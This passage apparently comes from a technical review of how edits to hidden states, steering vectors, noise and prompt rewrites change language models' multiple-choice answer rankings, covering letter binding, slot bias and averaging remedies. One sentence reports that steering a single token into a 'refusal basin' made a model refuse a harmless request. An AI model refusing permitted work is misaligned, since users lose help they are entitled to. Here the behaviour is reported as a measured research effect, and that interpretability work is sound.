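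They wanted to know whether the layers suppress meaningless disturbances more than meaningful ones. For meaningful directions, they used average differences between contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated the state towards mixtures of two directions. Let x and y be the amounts of movement along each, as fractions of the amount that breaks the plateau along that direction alone. The breaking points fit the curve

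x^p + y^p = 1.

A mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a single direction when p is 2, but has to go further when p is larger. The median p was about 2.3 for the contrast directions and 2.0 for random ones, so the model responds differently to the meaningful directions. The difference is modest, because at p = 2.3 an equal mixture has to move the state only about 5% further than a single direction does.

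Theories of how networks store more concepts than they have dimensions predict such a difference, because the network must remove interference between concepts without erasing the concepts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge other explanations for the plateaus. Training may have made the model robust, or later layers may move unusual states back to the region of ordinary ones.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) present evidence that later layers can move an altered hidden state back toward the states real text produces. They sent circular paths of hidden states through blocks of layers and measured where the layers spread neighbouring points apart. States from real text lay in areas of little spreading, separated from each other by a zone of strong spreading. Artificial states with the same averages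 and correlations as real ones had no such zone between them, but they behaved more like real states over successive layers.

On this account, steering works when it pushes a state across a barrier into another basin. Moving the state at a single token position into the refusal basin made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse a harmless request.

The flat stretches are consistent with the proportional growth in *Chaos in reason*, because a response can be proportional to the edit and still have a shallow slope. The linear formula then works until the edit reaches the steep part. A gradient measured inside the flat region can't be used to predict the jump beyond it.

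None of these experiments recorded the order of several options, which can change even within a flat region. Suppose that moving from one prompt's state to another changes the gap between two options by 8. If 2% of that change occurs in the flat region, the gap changes by 0.16 there, enough to reverse the order of oxygen and carbon dioxide.

### Decay in one direction, spread in others

A disturbance can also fade as it passes through the layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) added steering vectors for concepts such as "dust" or "betrayal" to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. The component of the disturbance along the added vector shrank exponentially over the later layers, and the direction of the disturbed state returned towards normal. Growth of the residual stream could explain the change in direction, but it would not shrink the component.

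By then, the information had reached other positions. Hahami and colleagues disturbed one of five sentences in layer 2 and found that, in layer 3, attention from the last position increased most towards that sentence in all 32 attention heads (the separate units of an attention block). They also asked the model which sentence they had disturbed, and converted the last position's hidden state at each layer into scores for the five sentence numbers. The correct number scored highest in 28% of trials at layer 4 and 72% by layer 20, compared with 20% for guessing. An edit can therefore still decide the top answer after it has nearly vanished along its original direction.

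In the same study, a strong injection in the first layer raised the logit of "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 when the question was whether the model had noticed an injection, and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The edit acted almost like a constant bonus for "YES", whatever the question. A similar bonus for the letter C would move option C up the ranking whenever it trailed the option above it by less than the bonus.

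### Why direction matters more than size

Later layers dampen some edits far more than others of similar length. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024), edits of equal length changed the next-token probabilities by different amounts depending on their direction. Purely random directions had less effect than directions with the same pattern of correlations as real hidden states. Testing with only plain Gaussian noise may therefore overstate a model's robustness to the disturbances that real inputs cause.

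Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared changes of direction and length within one part of the hidden state. This part excluded the direction of the predicted token and the few directions that varied most between prompts, which left thousands of dimensions. Scrambling its direction while roughly keeping its length changed the next-token probabilities about 60 times as much as halving its length did. (The measure was the KL divergence, which grows as two sets of probabilities move apart.)

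Part of that difference arises because scrambling moves the state farther than halving does. If scrambling turns a component to a right angle, it moves the state by 1.41 times the component's length, compared with 0.5 times for halving it. The normalization before each block also makes a model less sensitive to length than to direction.

Even a large rotation can have little effect if later layers correct it. Guda rotated the part of the state that best distinguishes the prompts, typically about four dimensions, by roughly 100 degrees in an early layer. By the second-to-last layer, it was back within 2 degrees of its original direction in all seven dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Recovery was weaker in three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. On more varied prompts, one of these was still about 30 degrees off. Guda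 measured changes in probabilities and generated text, so the experiments don't show whether the options in a question changed order.

### Predicting which rewrites break an answer

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested the first-order account on multiple-choice questions. They took 500 MMLU questions, each with six kinds of rewrite from an existing collection, and scored the options by letter in Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. Some rewrites add irrelevant information, while others change the grammar, for example to "It is nitrogen that…". They treated the difference between the hidden states for the original and the rewrite at the last position as the edit.

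Hu and colleagues included only questions that the model first answered correctly, 399 for Qwen and 428 for Gemma. A rewrite fails if a wrong answer becomes the top answer, which happened for 193 of Qwen's 2,394 rewrites (8%) and 185 of Gemma's 2,568 (7%). The margin here is the gap between the correct answer and its strongest competitor. All their results therefore concern the correct answer's lead, not the full order of the options.

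The linear estimate uses the gradient of the correct answer's lead over each wrong option, taken at layer 32 of Qwen's 64 layers. Multiplying this gradient by the difference between the two hidden states gives the predicted loss of lead, and dividing that loss by the original lead gives the relative loss. The study used only the largest relative loss. A value above 1 predicts a failure, but values that high almost never occurred, even though one rewrite in twelve failed.

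The linear estimate ranked the rewrites by risk less accurately than the margin on the original question did, even though the margin requires no information about the rewrite. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The linear estimate reached 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the margin.

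Two measurements from later layers improved the prediction. The first, displacement, is the distance between the hidden states for the original and the rewrite. The second, gain, is the factor by which that distance grows or shrinks over a few layers, from 52 to 54 in Qwen and from 38 to 45 in Gemma. The researchers combined both measurements with the margin in a simple statistical model, then tested it on questions and kinds of rewrite they had not used to fit it.

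| Basis of the prediction | Qwen, MMLU | Gemma, MMLU | Qwen, ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate at half depth | 0.683 | – | – |
| Original margin | 0.869 | 0.787 | 0.956 |
| Margin, displacement and gain | 0.953 | 0.910 | 0.926 |

The combination fitted on MMLU did worse than the margin alone on ReClor, a reading test that requires logical reasoning (last column). Only 15 rewrites failed in that test, so neither figure is precise. Hu and colleagues also chose the layers after looking at the MMLU results, which probably inflates the 0.953.

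Displacement and gain add information that the margin lacks. Rewrites of the same question share its original margin, so the margin can't distinguish those that fail from those that don't. In 625 pairs, each with one failed and one successful rewrite of the same question, the failed rewrite had the larger displacement 68% of the time and the larger gain 78% of the time. Some rewrites may have changed the question's meaning, but the score worked equally well on a subset that passed an AI check for this.

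Gradients can still give useful estimates, despite the poor result at layer 32. In a later test on 601 ReClor pairs, the researchers copied the rewrite's last-position state at layer 54 into the run on the original question. This changed the margin by 0.90 on average, and the linear estimate of that change was off by 0.18. Averaging the gradient along the whole path of the edit reduced the error to 0.13.

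The full rewrite changed the margin by 1.15 on average, and the copied state's effect differed from that change by 0.39. The gap between the estimate and the rewrite's effect came more from information at the other positions than from curvature, and any account that follows only the last position leaves that information out.

### Lengthwise and sideways change

Gain measures only distance, so Hu and colleagues split the change between two layers into two parts. If δ_a is the difference between the hidden states at the first layer and δ_b the difference at the second, then

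δ_b = (1 + q) δ_a + r,

where r is perpendicular to δ_a. The longitudinal part, q, stretches or shrinks the existing difference. The transverse part, r, is new and points sideways. With ρ as the length of r divided by the length of δ_a, Pythagoras's theorem gives

gain² = (1 + q)² + ρ².

Suppose a difference of length 10 shrinks to 8 along its original direction and picks up a sideways part of length 9. Its total length is then about 12, a gain of 1.2, even though the part along the original direction has shrunk. Another rewrite could have the same gain but a sideways part pointing the opposite way. If the first sideways part lowers the correct answer's margin, the second may raise it.

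In Qwen, the squared gain between layers 52 and 54 was 0.44 higher for failed rewrites than for successful rewrites of the same question. Most of that extra growth was sideways, with the squared sideways part accounting for 0.38 of the 0.44.

To test whether the sideways direction mattered, the researchers replaced the sideways direction of a failed rewrite with that of a successful rewrite of the same question, keeping q, ρ and the total distance unchanged. This repaired 33 of 44 failures (75%), compared with about 39% for random rotations of the same size. The reverse exchange broke 34% of the successful rewrites, compared with about 1% for random rotations. Random rotations may have repaired so many failures because they also remove part of the harmful direction.

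### Repairing answers with edits of equal size

In a simpler test, Hu and colleagues took 72 failed rewrites, 12 of each kind, and moved the hidden state at layer 54 halfway back to its value for the original question. They compared this with random edits of the same length, including some perpendicular to the line between the two states.

| Edit at layer 54 | Mean change in margin | Failures repaired |
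|---|---|---|
| Halfway to the original state | +2.153 | 51.4% |
| Random direction | +0.013 | 2.78% |
| Random perpendicular direction | −0.005 | 1.56% |

The contrast is strong evidence that an edit's size alone doesn't determine the outcome. It isn't evidence that a single direction corrects answers in general, because each edit was calculated from that question's own original state. In a larger set of 187 failures, replacing the whole last-position state repaired 80.7%. The rest presumably depended on information at other positions.

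The effect of an edit also depended on its layer. When Hu and colleagues held the length of the edit fixed for each question, a move towards the original state raised the margin by 0.023 at layer 40, 0.269 at layer 52, 0.465 at layer 54 and 0.417 at layer 56. Hahami and colleagues found instead that only early injections affected the answer, but they injected into sentences earlier in the prompt, and attention needed several layers to carry the signal to the answer position. Hu and colleagues edited the answer position itself, where a late edit passes through fewer layers that could weaken it.

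Bringing a disturbed state closer to its original doesn't always restore the answer. In Gemma, replacing the last-position state at layer 38 reduced the difference from the original at layer 45 but repaired only 4 of 24 failures. In Qwen, the researchers restored the output of a single attention or feed-forward block across all kinds of rewrites, including successful ones, and found no clear average benefit. Some rewrites had increased the correct answer's margin, and restoring the block's output undid that improvement.

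Restoring the output of the attention block in layer 54 repaired 13 of 27 failures on new ReClor questions, while 108 random edits of matched size repaired none. The block was chosen before it was tested on these questions.

### The same rewrite under four option orders

Hu and colleagues also presented each ReClor question with its options in four orders, moving every option along by one letter each time. They kept the 189 questions that Qwen answered correctly in all four orders before any rewriting, which left 538 rewrites. Of these, 32 failed in at least one order. Twenty-eight failed in one order, three failed in two orders, one failed in three orders, and none failed in all four.

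Failures were rare enough that some of this would happen by chance. If the 37 individual failures had been scattered at random over the rewrites and orders, only about one rewrite would have failed more than once, but four did. The wording therefore has some effect of its own, but whether it causes a failure depends heavily on the order of the options.

For each answer order, the researchers calculated a separate correction from the original question in that order. These corrections repaired 16 of the 37 failures. Corrections from other questions with the same correct letter, adjusted to the same size, worked in 10 of 148 attempts, and random edits never worked. The useful corrections therefore did more than push the model towards the correct letter.

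A correction from the wrong layout could do harm. When the researchers inserted the attention output from the question's first layout into a run with a different layout, Qwen chose the letter that had been correct in the first layout 24.8% of the time, compared with 0.5% without the edit. These edits were typically about five times as large as the matching corrections, which may explain part of the effect.

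## How do answer letters and positions affect the order of the options?

Under letter scoring, the model has to turn a preference for nitrogen into a preference for the letter B. An edit can therefore disturb the ranking by changing either how well an option seems to answer the question or how strongly the model favours the letter beside it. In Hu and colleagues' reading test, a rewrite could break an answer under one option order and leave it intact under another.

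### From an answer to its letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied when this conversion happens in two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used school science questions to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates. One probe used the hidden state at the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. It was accurate from the middle layers through the late ones. The probe scores every option, so it could rank all four, but the researchers tested only how well the scores identified the chosen option.

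Another probe predicted the winner from positions after the whole list. It succeeded in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only in later layers at the closing words "Answer: (". Wong and colleagues then shuffled the letters but left the texts in place, so that a list might run C, A, D, B. At the line break, the same probe still found the winner's place in the list but not its new letter, and near the end of the prompt the reverse was true. They conclude that the model first selects a winning option and later binds it to a letter.

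Their patching experiments support the later stage better than the earlier one. They took the part of the hidden state that the winner probe reads, copied it from one run into another, and measured how far the logit of the first run's answer letter recovered. Copying it at the line break after the last option had almost no effect, while copying it at the final opening bracket restored the logit fully or overshot. The winner can be read early, but that early trace doesn't seem to control the output.

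A narrower edit at the line breaks did have an effect. In prompts with two letters exchanged, the researchers copied only the component along the per-option probe's direction. In Llama, this restored 87% of the lost logit when they matched the options by letter and none when they matched them by text. In Qwen, it restored 45% and 5%, respectively. Copying the full hidden state, by contrast, worked well when they matched the options by text. The state after an option thus appears to combine rich information about the text with a smaller component tied to the letter. All these results concern the logit of one letter, not the order of the four.

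Attention heads do much of the converting from answer to letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) traced this process in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. It found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks) supplied 80% of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter's logit. Some of these are "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last position to the correct answer's letter and raise its logit. Other heads carry information from the correct answer's text to the last position, which helps the correct letter heads attend to the right letter. This explanation is partial, since a simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost prediction quality when random capitals replaced A to D.

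Chinchilla also has "single letter" heads, which attend mostly to one fixed letter whichever answer is correct. These heads could plausibly cause slot preference, but Lieberum and colleagues did not test that. The choice of letters matters too. When the options have unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, some models first favour A to D and switch to the labels in the prompt only in a late layer, according to *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024).

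In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found a similar mechanism in four newer model families. They added passages arguing for a wrong answer and studied the questions on which the model then chose that answer. A few heads in the middle layers copy whichever option they attend to, and the passage redirects their attention. Restoring only the attention pattern of the main head in Llama 3 raised the correct option's probability by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 for restoring the head's whole output.

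A single number at the end of each option largely determines how much attention the option receives. Raising the number for any option made the model choose that option more often. These numbers rank all the options, but Sun and colleagues recorded only which option the model chose and the probability of the correct option.

### Why one correctness score is not enough

The online essay *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that models can't answer multiple-choice questions solely by measuring each option's correctness along one direction in the hidden state at the end of that option. If the question is which hand would win at rock-paper-scissors, the correctness of the first option depends on options that the model has not yet processed. If the options come before the question, no option can have a correctness score at its own position, because the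 model can't attend to later text.

Some models still answer most questions correctly when the options come before the question. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 92% of a set of science questions correctly in this format, compared with 99% with the question first. In three combinations of a Llama model and a question set, nearly the same attention heads contributed most to the correct answer in both formats.

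The overlap is suggestive, but the same heads could use different information in the two formats. According to the essay, a correctness score may also help when one is available. A comparison made after the last option would solve the rock-paper-scissors problem, so that part of the objection doesn't rule out the two-stage account. But the timing of the stages depends on the prompt. When the options come before the question, the model can't have picked a winner by the end of the list, so an edit there can't disturb one.

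### A content score plus a slot score

A much simpler description ignores the internal steps. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, assume that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's preference for that letter multiplied by its belief in the option beside it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Up to a constant that all the options share, the logit of option i in slot k is

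z_i = c_i + s_k,

where c_i is the content score and s_k is the slot score. A slot is a letter together with its position, since A normally comes first. The content score must not depend on the order of the options, and the slot score must not depend on which options stand where, though it may vary from question to question.

Models can strongly favor certain answer letters or positions. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters, LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta, chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. On the full test, its accuracy was 68.2% when every correct answer was at A and 41.2% when every correct answer was at D. The small models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) chose the first letter about 95% of the time, whatever the options were.

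Two recent designs directly separate the effect of an option's position from that of its content. *Maya a1* (2026) gives every option the same description, so any remaining preference must come from the option's position or name. Training a model on shuffled options removed most of the flips that depended on content, but a preference for certain positions reappeared when the descriptions were identical. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) hides the question and places the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If the model responds only to position, its four accuracies sum to 1. For Amazon's Nova Pro they summed to 1.085, an average of 27.1%, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. *Maya a1* measures the probability that the model gives each position, while the second paper measures only the model's top choice.

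The effect on the lower ranks follows from the formula. Suppose the content scores for the atmosphere question are 6.0 for nitrogen, 2.1 for carbon dioxide, 1.8 for oxygen and 0.7 for argon. Let the slot scores be 0.3 for A, 0 for B, −0.1 for C and −0.2 for D. In the original order, the sums are 6.0 for nitrogen, 2.1 for oxygen, 2.0 for carbon dioxide and 0.5 for argon, the same logits as in the earlier example.

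Oxygen ranks second because slot A scores 0.4 higher than slot C, which outweighs carbon dioxide's 0.3 lead in content. By content alone, carbon dioxide would be second. An edit that lowers only slot A's score, by 0.2, moves carbon dioxide back to second place. Nitrogen stays first, and its lead over second place grows from 3.9 to 4.0. Oxygen would rank first only if slot A's advantage over slot B rose from 0.3 to more than 4.2.

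This is an inference from the model, because none of these studies changed only the slot scores inside a network and recorded the order of the wrong answers. The closest evidence comes from Hahami and colleagues, whose injection raised "YES" relative to "NO" by almost the same amount regardless of the question. Wong and colleagues also found a letter component after each option, which suggests that an edit could affect the letter more than the content. The weak point of the inference is its assumption that the two scores add, which can be tested by reordering the options.

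### What averaging over option orders cancels

In a cyclic reordering, every option moves along by one letter and the last option moves to the front. Four options have four such orders, and each option stands in each slot exactly once. In the additive model, the example gives these logits:

| Options at A, B, C, D | Nitrogen | Carbon dioxide | Oxygen | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, argon | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
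| Argon, oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Carbon dioxide, argon, oxygen, nitrogen | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Nitrogen, carbon dioxide, argon, oxygen | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | 6.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

Averaging adds the mean of the four slot scores (here zero) to every option, so it recovers the ranking by content. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* averages log-probabilities, which give the same ranking as logits because the softmax subtracts the same number from every option's logit within each order. Zheng and colleagues average the probabilities themselves in one of their methods. This cancels the slot scores only approximately, because the softmax denominator changes from order to order.

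The cancellation fails if an option's score depends on its neighbours. In three of the four orders above, carbon dioxide comes directly after nitrogen. If coming after nitrogen raises or lowers its score, most of that effect remains in the average. Starting from a different order would produce different neighbours and possibly a different average.

Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Consider, Then Choose*. They averaged log-probabilities over the cyclic orders, then shuffled the options and averaged again. If the scores simply added, shuffling would never change the top answer. With Qwen3-8B, it changed 22.8% of the ordinary answers and 11.6% of the averaged ones (the mean over five datasets). On two datasets cut down to two options, where the cyclic orders are the only orders, averaging left one and two flips in 300 questions. Small numerical differences probably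 explain those few flips, but not the 11.6%.

Another experiment suggests that the additive model leaves out an effect of how the weaker options are arranged. Huang and colleagues took questions with 20 options and shuffled only the 17 with the lowest scores when the model evaluated each option alone. The other three kept their letters and positions, so their additive scores couldn't change. But 15.3% of Qwen's top answers changed, about as many as when the researchers shuffled only those three (14.0%). For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 6.0% and 7.2%, respectively.

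The additive model could explain some of these flips if a low-rated option moved into a favoured slot and became the top answer. But after full shuffles of one of the two datasets, both the old and the new answer were among Qwen's three candidates in 80% of flips. In any partial-shuffle flip where both answers were also candidates, rearranging the other options must have changed the candidates' scores. The additive model is therefore a useful first approximation, but it is least reliable for near ties, where a small interaction can decide the order.

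### Twenty options and the Runoff rule

Huang and colleagues asked the model about each option separately, so that the order of the options couldn't affect its preferences. Each option's score was the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and a softmax turned the scores into shares. With 20 options, the top three held 99.9% of the probability on 83% of questions about banking requests and 93% of questions about newsgroup topics. The other 17 shared the remaining 0.1%, but their ranking isn't necessarily fragile, because tiny probabilities can still have well-separated logits. For example, the logits for probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00001 differ by 2.3.

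The flip rate under shuffling grew with the number of options. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 4.7% with two options to 17.0% with 20 on the banking questions, and from 5.3% to 18.7% on the newsgroup questions. This may be because the model was less certain when it had more options. In the separate judgements, its favourite had a share of at least 0.999 on 82% of questions with two options, but on only 43% with 20. Shuffling changed 7% of the top answers where the model was this certain, but more than a third where the favourite's share was below 0.8.

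When all 20 options appeared together, the model's confidence showed little of this difference. Its average probability for the top answer was 93% on the least certain questions and 99.5% on the most certain. The top answer can therefore lead by a wide margin in a single listing and still depend on the layout.

Huang and colleagues' remedy, Runoff, has two steps. It first scores each option alone and keeps the fewest top-scoring options that together hold at least 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three. It then lists these finalists in order of their scores and averages the log-probabilities over all cyclic orders of that list. Runoff doesn't use the original order of the options, so that order can't affect the result. With four finalists out of 20 options, the model processes 20 + 4² = 36 options, instead of the 20² = 400 that ordinary cyclic averaging requires.

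| Mean over five datasets | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: flip rate | Gemma 4 12B: accuracy | Gemma 4 12B: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One listing | 63.5% | 22.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% |
| Cyclic averaging | 66.8% | 11.6% | 73.8% | 7.1% |
| Runoff | 65.8% | 0.0% | 72.2% | 0.0% |

Runoff loses some accuracy, mainly on reasoning questions, where the correct answer is more often eliminated before the final round. A few answers from some closed models also still flipped, because these models can return different probabilities for identical requests.

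Runoff is also weak as a way to rank all the options, because the eliminated options keep the shares from their separate judgements and the model never compares them with each other. A method that protects against reordering doesn't necessarily protect against edited activations. An edit can change the separate scores, and a small change near the cut-off can change which options reach the final.

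### How often answers change and where they land

Studies of option order often summarize slot preference in one number, for example how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show that this number mixes two behaviours. They present each question in all its cyclic orders. If the model always chooses the same text, its answers land once on each letter. Only questions whose chosen text changes can make the letter counts uneven. It follows exactly that

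standard deviation of the letter shares = flip rate × positional skew.

The flip rate here is the share of questions whose top answer changes in at least one order. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among only those questions.

Suppose 20% of questions flip, and their answers fall on A, B, C and D in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The skew, which is the standard deviation of these shares, is 0.112. If the answers to the other questions are evenly split, the shares over all questions are 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%. Their standard deviation is 0.022, or 0.2 × 0.112. Another model could also have an overall standard deviation of 0.022 with twice as many flips and half the skew.

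Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Flips were more common on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. The changing answers leaned towards certain letters, which reflected letter preference, since the model favoured the same letters on a separate set of questions.

PriDe, a common remedy from Zheng and colleagues, estimates the model's average letter preference from a few questions and divides it out of the answer probabilities for the rest. It reduced the skew but left the flip rate almost unchanged. If the additive model were exact and the estimate were right for every question, all the flips would disappear. But the remaining flips are weaker evidence against the additive model than Huang and colleagues' result, because PriDe applies one average preference to every question, while cyclic averaging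 also cancels preferences that vary between questions.

The other remedy combines each order with its reverse by multiplying the two probabilities of each option. This removed about a third of the flips. Reversal pairs A with D and B with C, so it cancels a steady drift from A to D but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. In the atmosphere example, it would put carbon dioxide ahead of oxygen by 0.2, less than the true content gap of 0.3. Fewer flips also didn't always mean better answers, because accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points while the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

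Testing only cyclic orders misses some of the instability. On the four-option tests that Ok and colleagues ran in all 24 orders, 47% of questions flipped at least once, compared with 38% in the four cyclic orders alone.

The flip rate and the skew depend only on the top answer. In the table of cyclic orders above, oxygen ranks second in the original order and third in the other three, but nitrogen always ranks first, so the question counts as stable and adds nothing to either measure.

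## What have experiments with noise, steering and compression found?

Researchers have disturbed models with noise, steering vectors, compression and hidden states from other prompts. The results show how easily a top answer or a margin changes, but much less about the lower ranks. Many of the questions have only two options, so the sign of the margin determines the whole ranking, and most of the other experiments recorded only the model's choice.

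### Noise in the hidden states

Jerge and Evans tested five open models on two sets of school maths problems and on MMLU, whose questions have four options. In their method, a model does part of its reasoning without words, feeding its last hidden state back in as the next input for up to eight steps before it writes an answer. They add noise to the first of these states.

In one experiment, the length of the noise ranged from zero to 50 times the length of the hidden state. Accuracy stayed nearly level under weak noise, then fell steeply and flattened out near the level expected from guessing. When the noise was 20% as long as the hidden state, accuracy was still within 2–5% of its level without noise.

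Accuracy stays steady even though individual answers often differ between runs. Jerge and Evans ran each question five times with fresh noise at the 20% level. On MMLU, all five answers matched on only 26% to 51% of questions, depending on the model.

The noise didn't cause all of this disagreement. When Qwen2.5-7B answered maths problems, a majority vote over five runs raised accuracy from 71.0% to 76.4% without noise, and to 78.2% with it. Voting wouldn't have changed the accuracy if the five runs without noise had been identical, so they must have differed for some other reason, probably random sampling of the words. The disagreement is therefore an upper limit on the effect of the noise rather than a flip rate.

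Agreement across noisy runs also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In four of the models, unanimous MMLU answers were right 77% to 87% of the time, compared with 48% to 65% for single runs. In gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, unanimous answers were hardly more likely to be right than single runs (39% versus 37%).

Jerge and Evans recorded only the final written answer, so their data can't show whether the noise reordered the options below it.

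### Random noise can have a consistent effect

The formula for the chance of a swap assumes that noise is as likely to widen a gap as to narrow it. This is true of Gaussian noise added to the final hidden state, but when noise is added earlier, the layers after it can alter its effect.

Fornasiere and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that noise can push models toward one particular answer. They showed eight models a single sentence, disturbed the activations at its tokens and asked whether a perturbation had been applied, with "Yes" and "No" as the options. Without noise, no model chose "Yes" more than 12.6% of the time. With the strongest Gaussian noise in each model's test range, most models chose it at least 95.9% of the time. In those models, the noise must have shifted the margin between the two answers toward "Yes", rather than only scattering it evenly around its original value.

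A consistent effect requires one more term in the formula. If μ is the average change in the gap, then

P(swap) = Φ(−(gap + μ)/σ).

Suppose oxygen leads carbon dioxide by 0.1 and σ is 0.3, as before. If the noise also lowers oxygen's lead by 0.2 on average, the two options swap in 63% of runs instead of 37%. The earlier limit of 50% applies only when μ is zero.

Fornasiere and colleagues then asked the models the harder question of whether the disturbance was dropout or noise. Two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, answered correctly more often as either disturbance grew stronger. None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "X" and "Y", produced the same pattern.

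The labels still had a large effect on the top answer. Qwen3-32B strongly preferred the word "dropout", so its correct "noise" answers rose only from 4.4% to 14.5% as the noise grew. When the researchers renamed the options "masking" and "jitter", the model had almost no initial preference and correctly identified the noise in up to 86.7% of trials. Whether the top answer changes therefore depends on the initial margin between the options as well as on the effect of the noise, and the study recorded only the top answer.

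### Does an injected vector simply favour "yes"?

A model that answers "yes" when asked about a disturbance in its activations hasn't necessarily detected it. The online post *Introspection or confusion?* argues that the disturbance can change the answer to any yes/no question. Its author worked mainly with Mistral Small, a 22-billion-parameter model, and added a steering vector to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The vector was the difference between the hidden states for "Hi! How are you?" and the same words in capitals.

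In one steering experiment, the model was asked whether it detected an injected thought and, separately, whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. Without the steering vector, it answered "no" to both. As the vector's strength increased, the logit of "yes" rose relative to "no" in a similar way on both questions. At one intermediate strength the model answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, but only because "yes" overtook "no" at a slightly lower strength on the first. This pair of answers could be mistaken for evidence that the model detected the injected thought.

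This resembles the nearly constant bonus for "yes" that Hahami and colleagues measured. The post offers a different explanation, that a strong disturbance disrupts the model and pulls the margin towards zero, roughly its average over all questions. A firm "no" then moves towards "yes".

For questions whose correct answer is "yes", a constant bonus would make that answer more likely, whereas confusion would make it less likely. The post's control question has the answer "no", so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

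Fornasiere and colleagues included control questions whose correct answer was "no" and others whose correct answer was "yes". When the correct answer was "no", the models rarely chose "yes" (at most 17.1% of the time). When it was "yes", most models chose it only slightly less often under strong disturbances. These results are evidence against the idea that disturbances generally push models towards "yes", at least for random noise in an earlier sentence. They are weaker evidence against confusion, because the top answer's lead can shrink a lot before another answer overtakes it.

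A reader who repeated the post's test of injected vectors on two Gemma 2 models found that some vectors shifted the answers to both questions together, while others mainly affected answers to the question about injected thoughts.

With four options, a bonus for one letter could reorder the lower ranks, whereas confusion that shrinks every gap between the options by the same proportion would not.

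### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many individual questions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied contrastive activation addition in Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model. The tests used 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour, such as whether it would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week.

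For each set, Braun built a steering vector from 250 questions and added it at layer 13 while the model answered 500 others. The thesis reports the change in the margin between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't.

The margin moved in the intended direction on average, but it moved the opposite way on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets. If the changes were normally distributed and a third of them were below zero, their standard deviation would be about 2.3 times their mean, so the variation between questions would be much larger than the average effect.

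Braun counted how often the margin moved in each direction, so the results show how unevenly a steering vector affects the margin but not how many answers changed.

The training data partly predict which behaviours are hard to steer. Steering was more reliable when the individual hidden-state differences that make up the vector pointed in similar directions. On average, these differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable sets, because there they largely cancelled out.

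In the first-order account, a vector changes the margin by its dot product with the margin's gradient. That gradient varies between questions, so the same vector can widen the margin on one question and narrow it on another. The same reasoning would apply to the gap between second and third place, but Braun's questions have only two options.

Braun tried seven kinds of training prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, but this didn't solve the problem. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), but their average effects were similar. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less, and were negatively correlated for some pairs of prompt types. Whether a margin moved the wrong way therefore depended on the vector as well as the question.

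### Which answer gains from a fixed vector?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that the outcome depends on which answer the model already preferred. They start from a formula for two answers, a and b. Let p be an answer's probability before the edit and p′ its probability afterwards, and let

G(a) = ln(p′(a)/p(a))

be the relative gain of answer a. Then

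ln(p′(a)/p′(b)) = ln(p(a)/p(b)) + G(a) − G(b).

The left side is the new log odds of a over b, which equals the new logit gap. The formula follows from the definition of G, so it holds for every edit and every pair of options.

In the atmosphere example, oxygen leads carbon dioxide by 0.1. Suppose an edit multiplies oxygen's probability by 1.2 and carbon dioxide's by 1.4. Their log-probabilities rise by about 0.18 and 0.34, so the gap becomes about −0.05 and carbon dioxide moves ahead. Both options gained probability, presumably because nitrogen lost some, but the edit changes the gap between them only by the difference between their log-probability gains.

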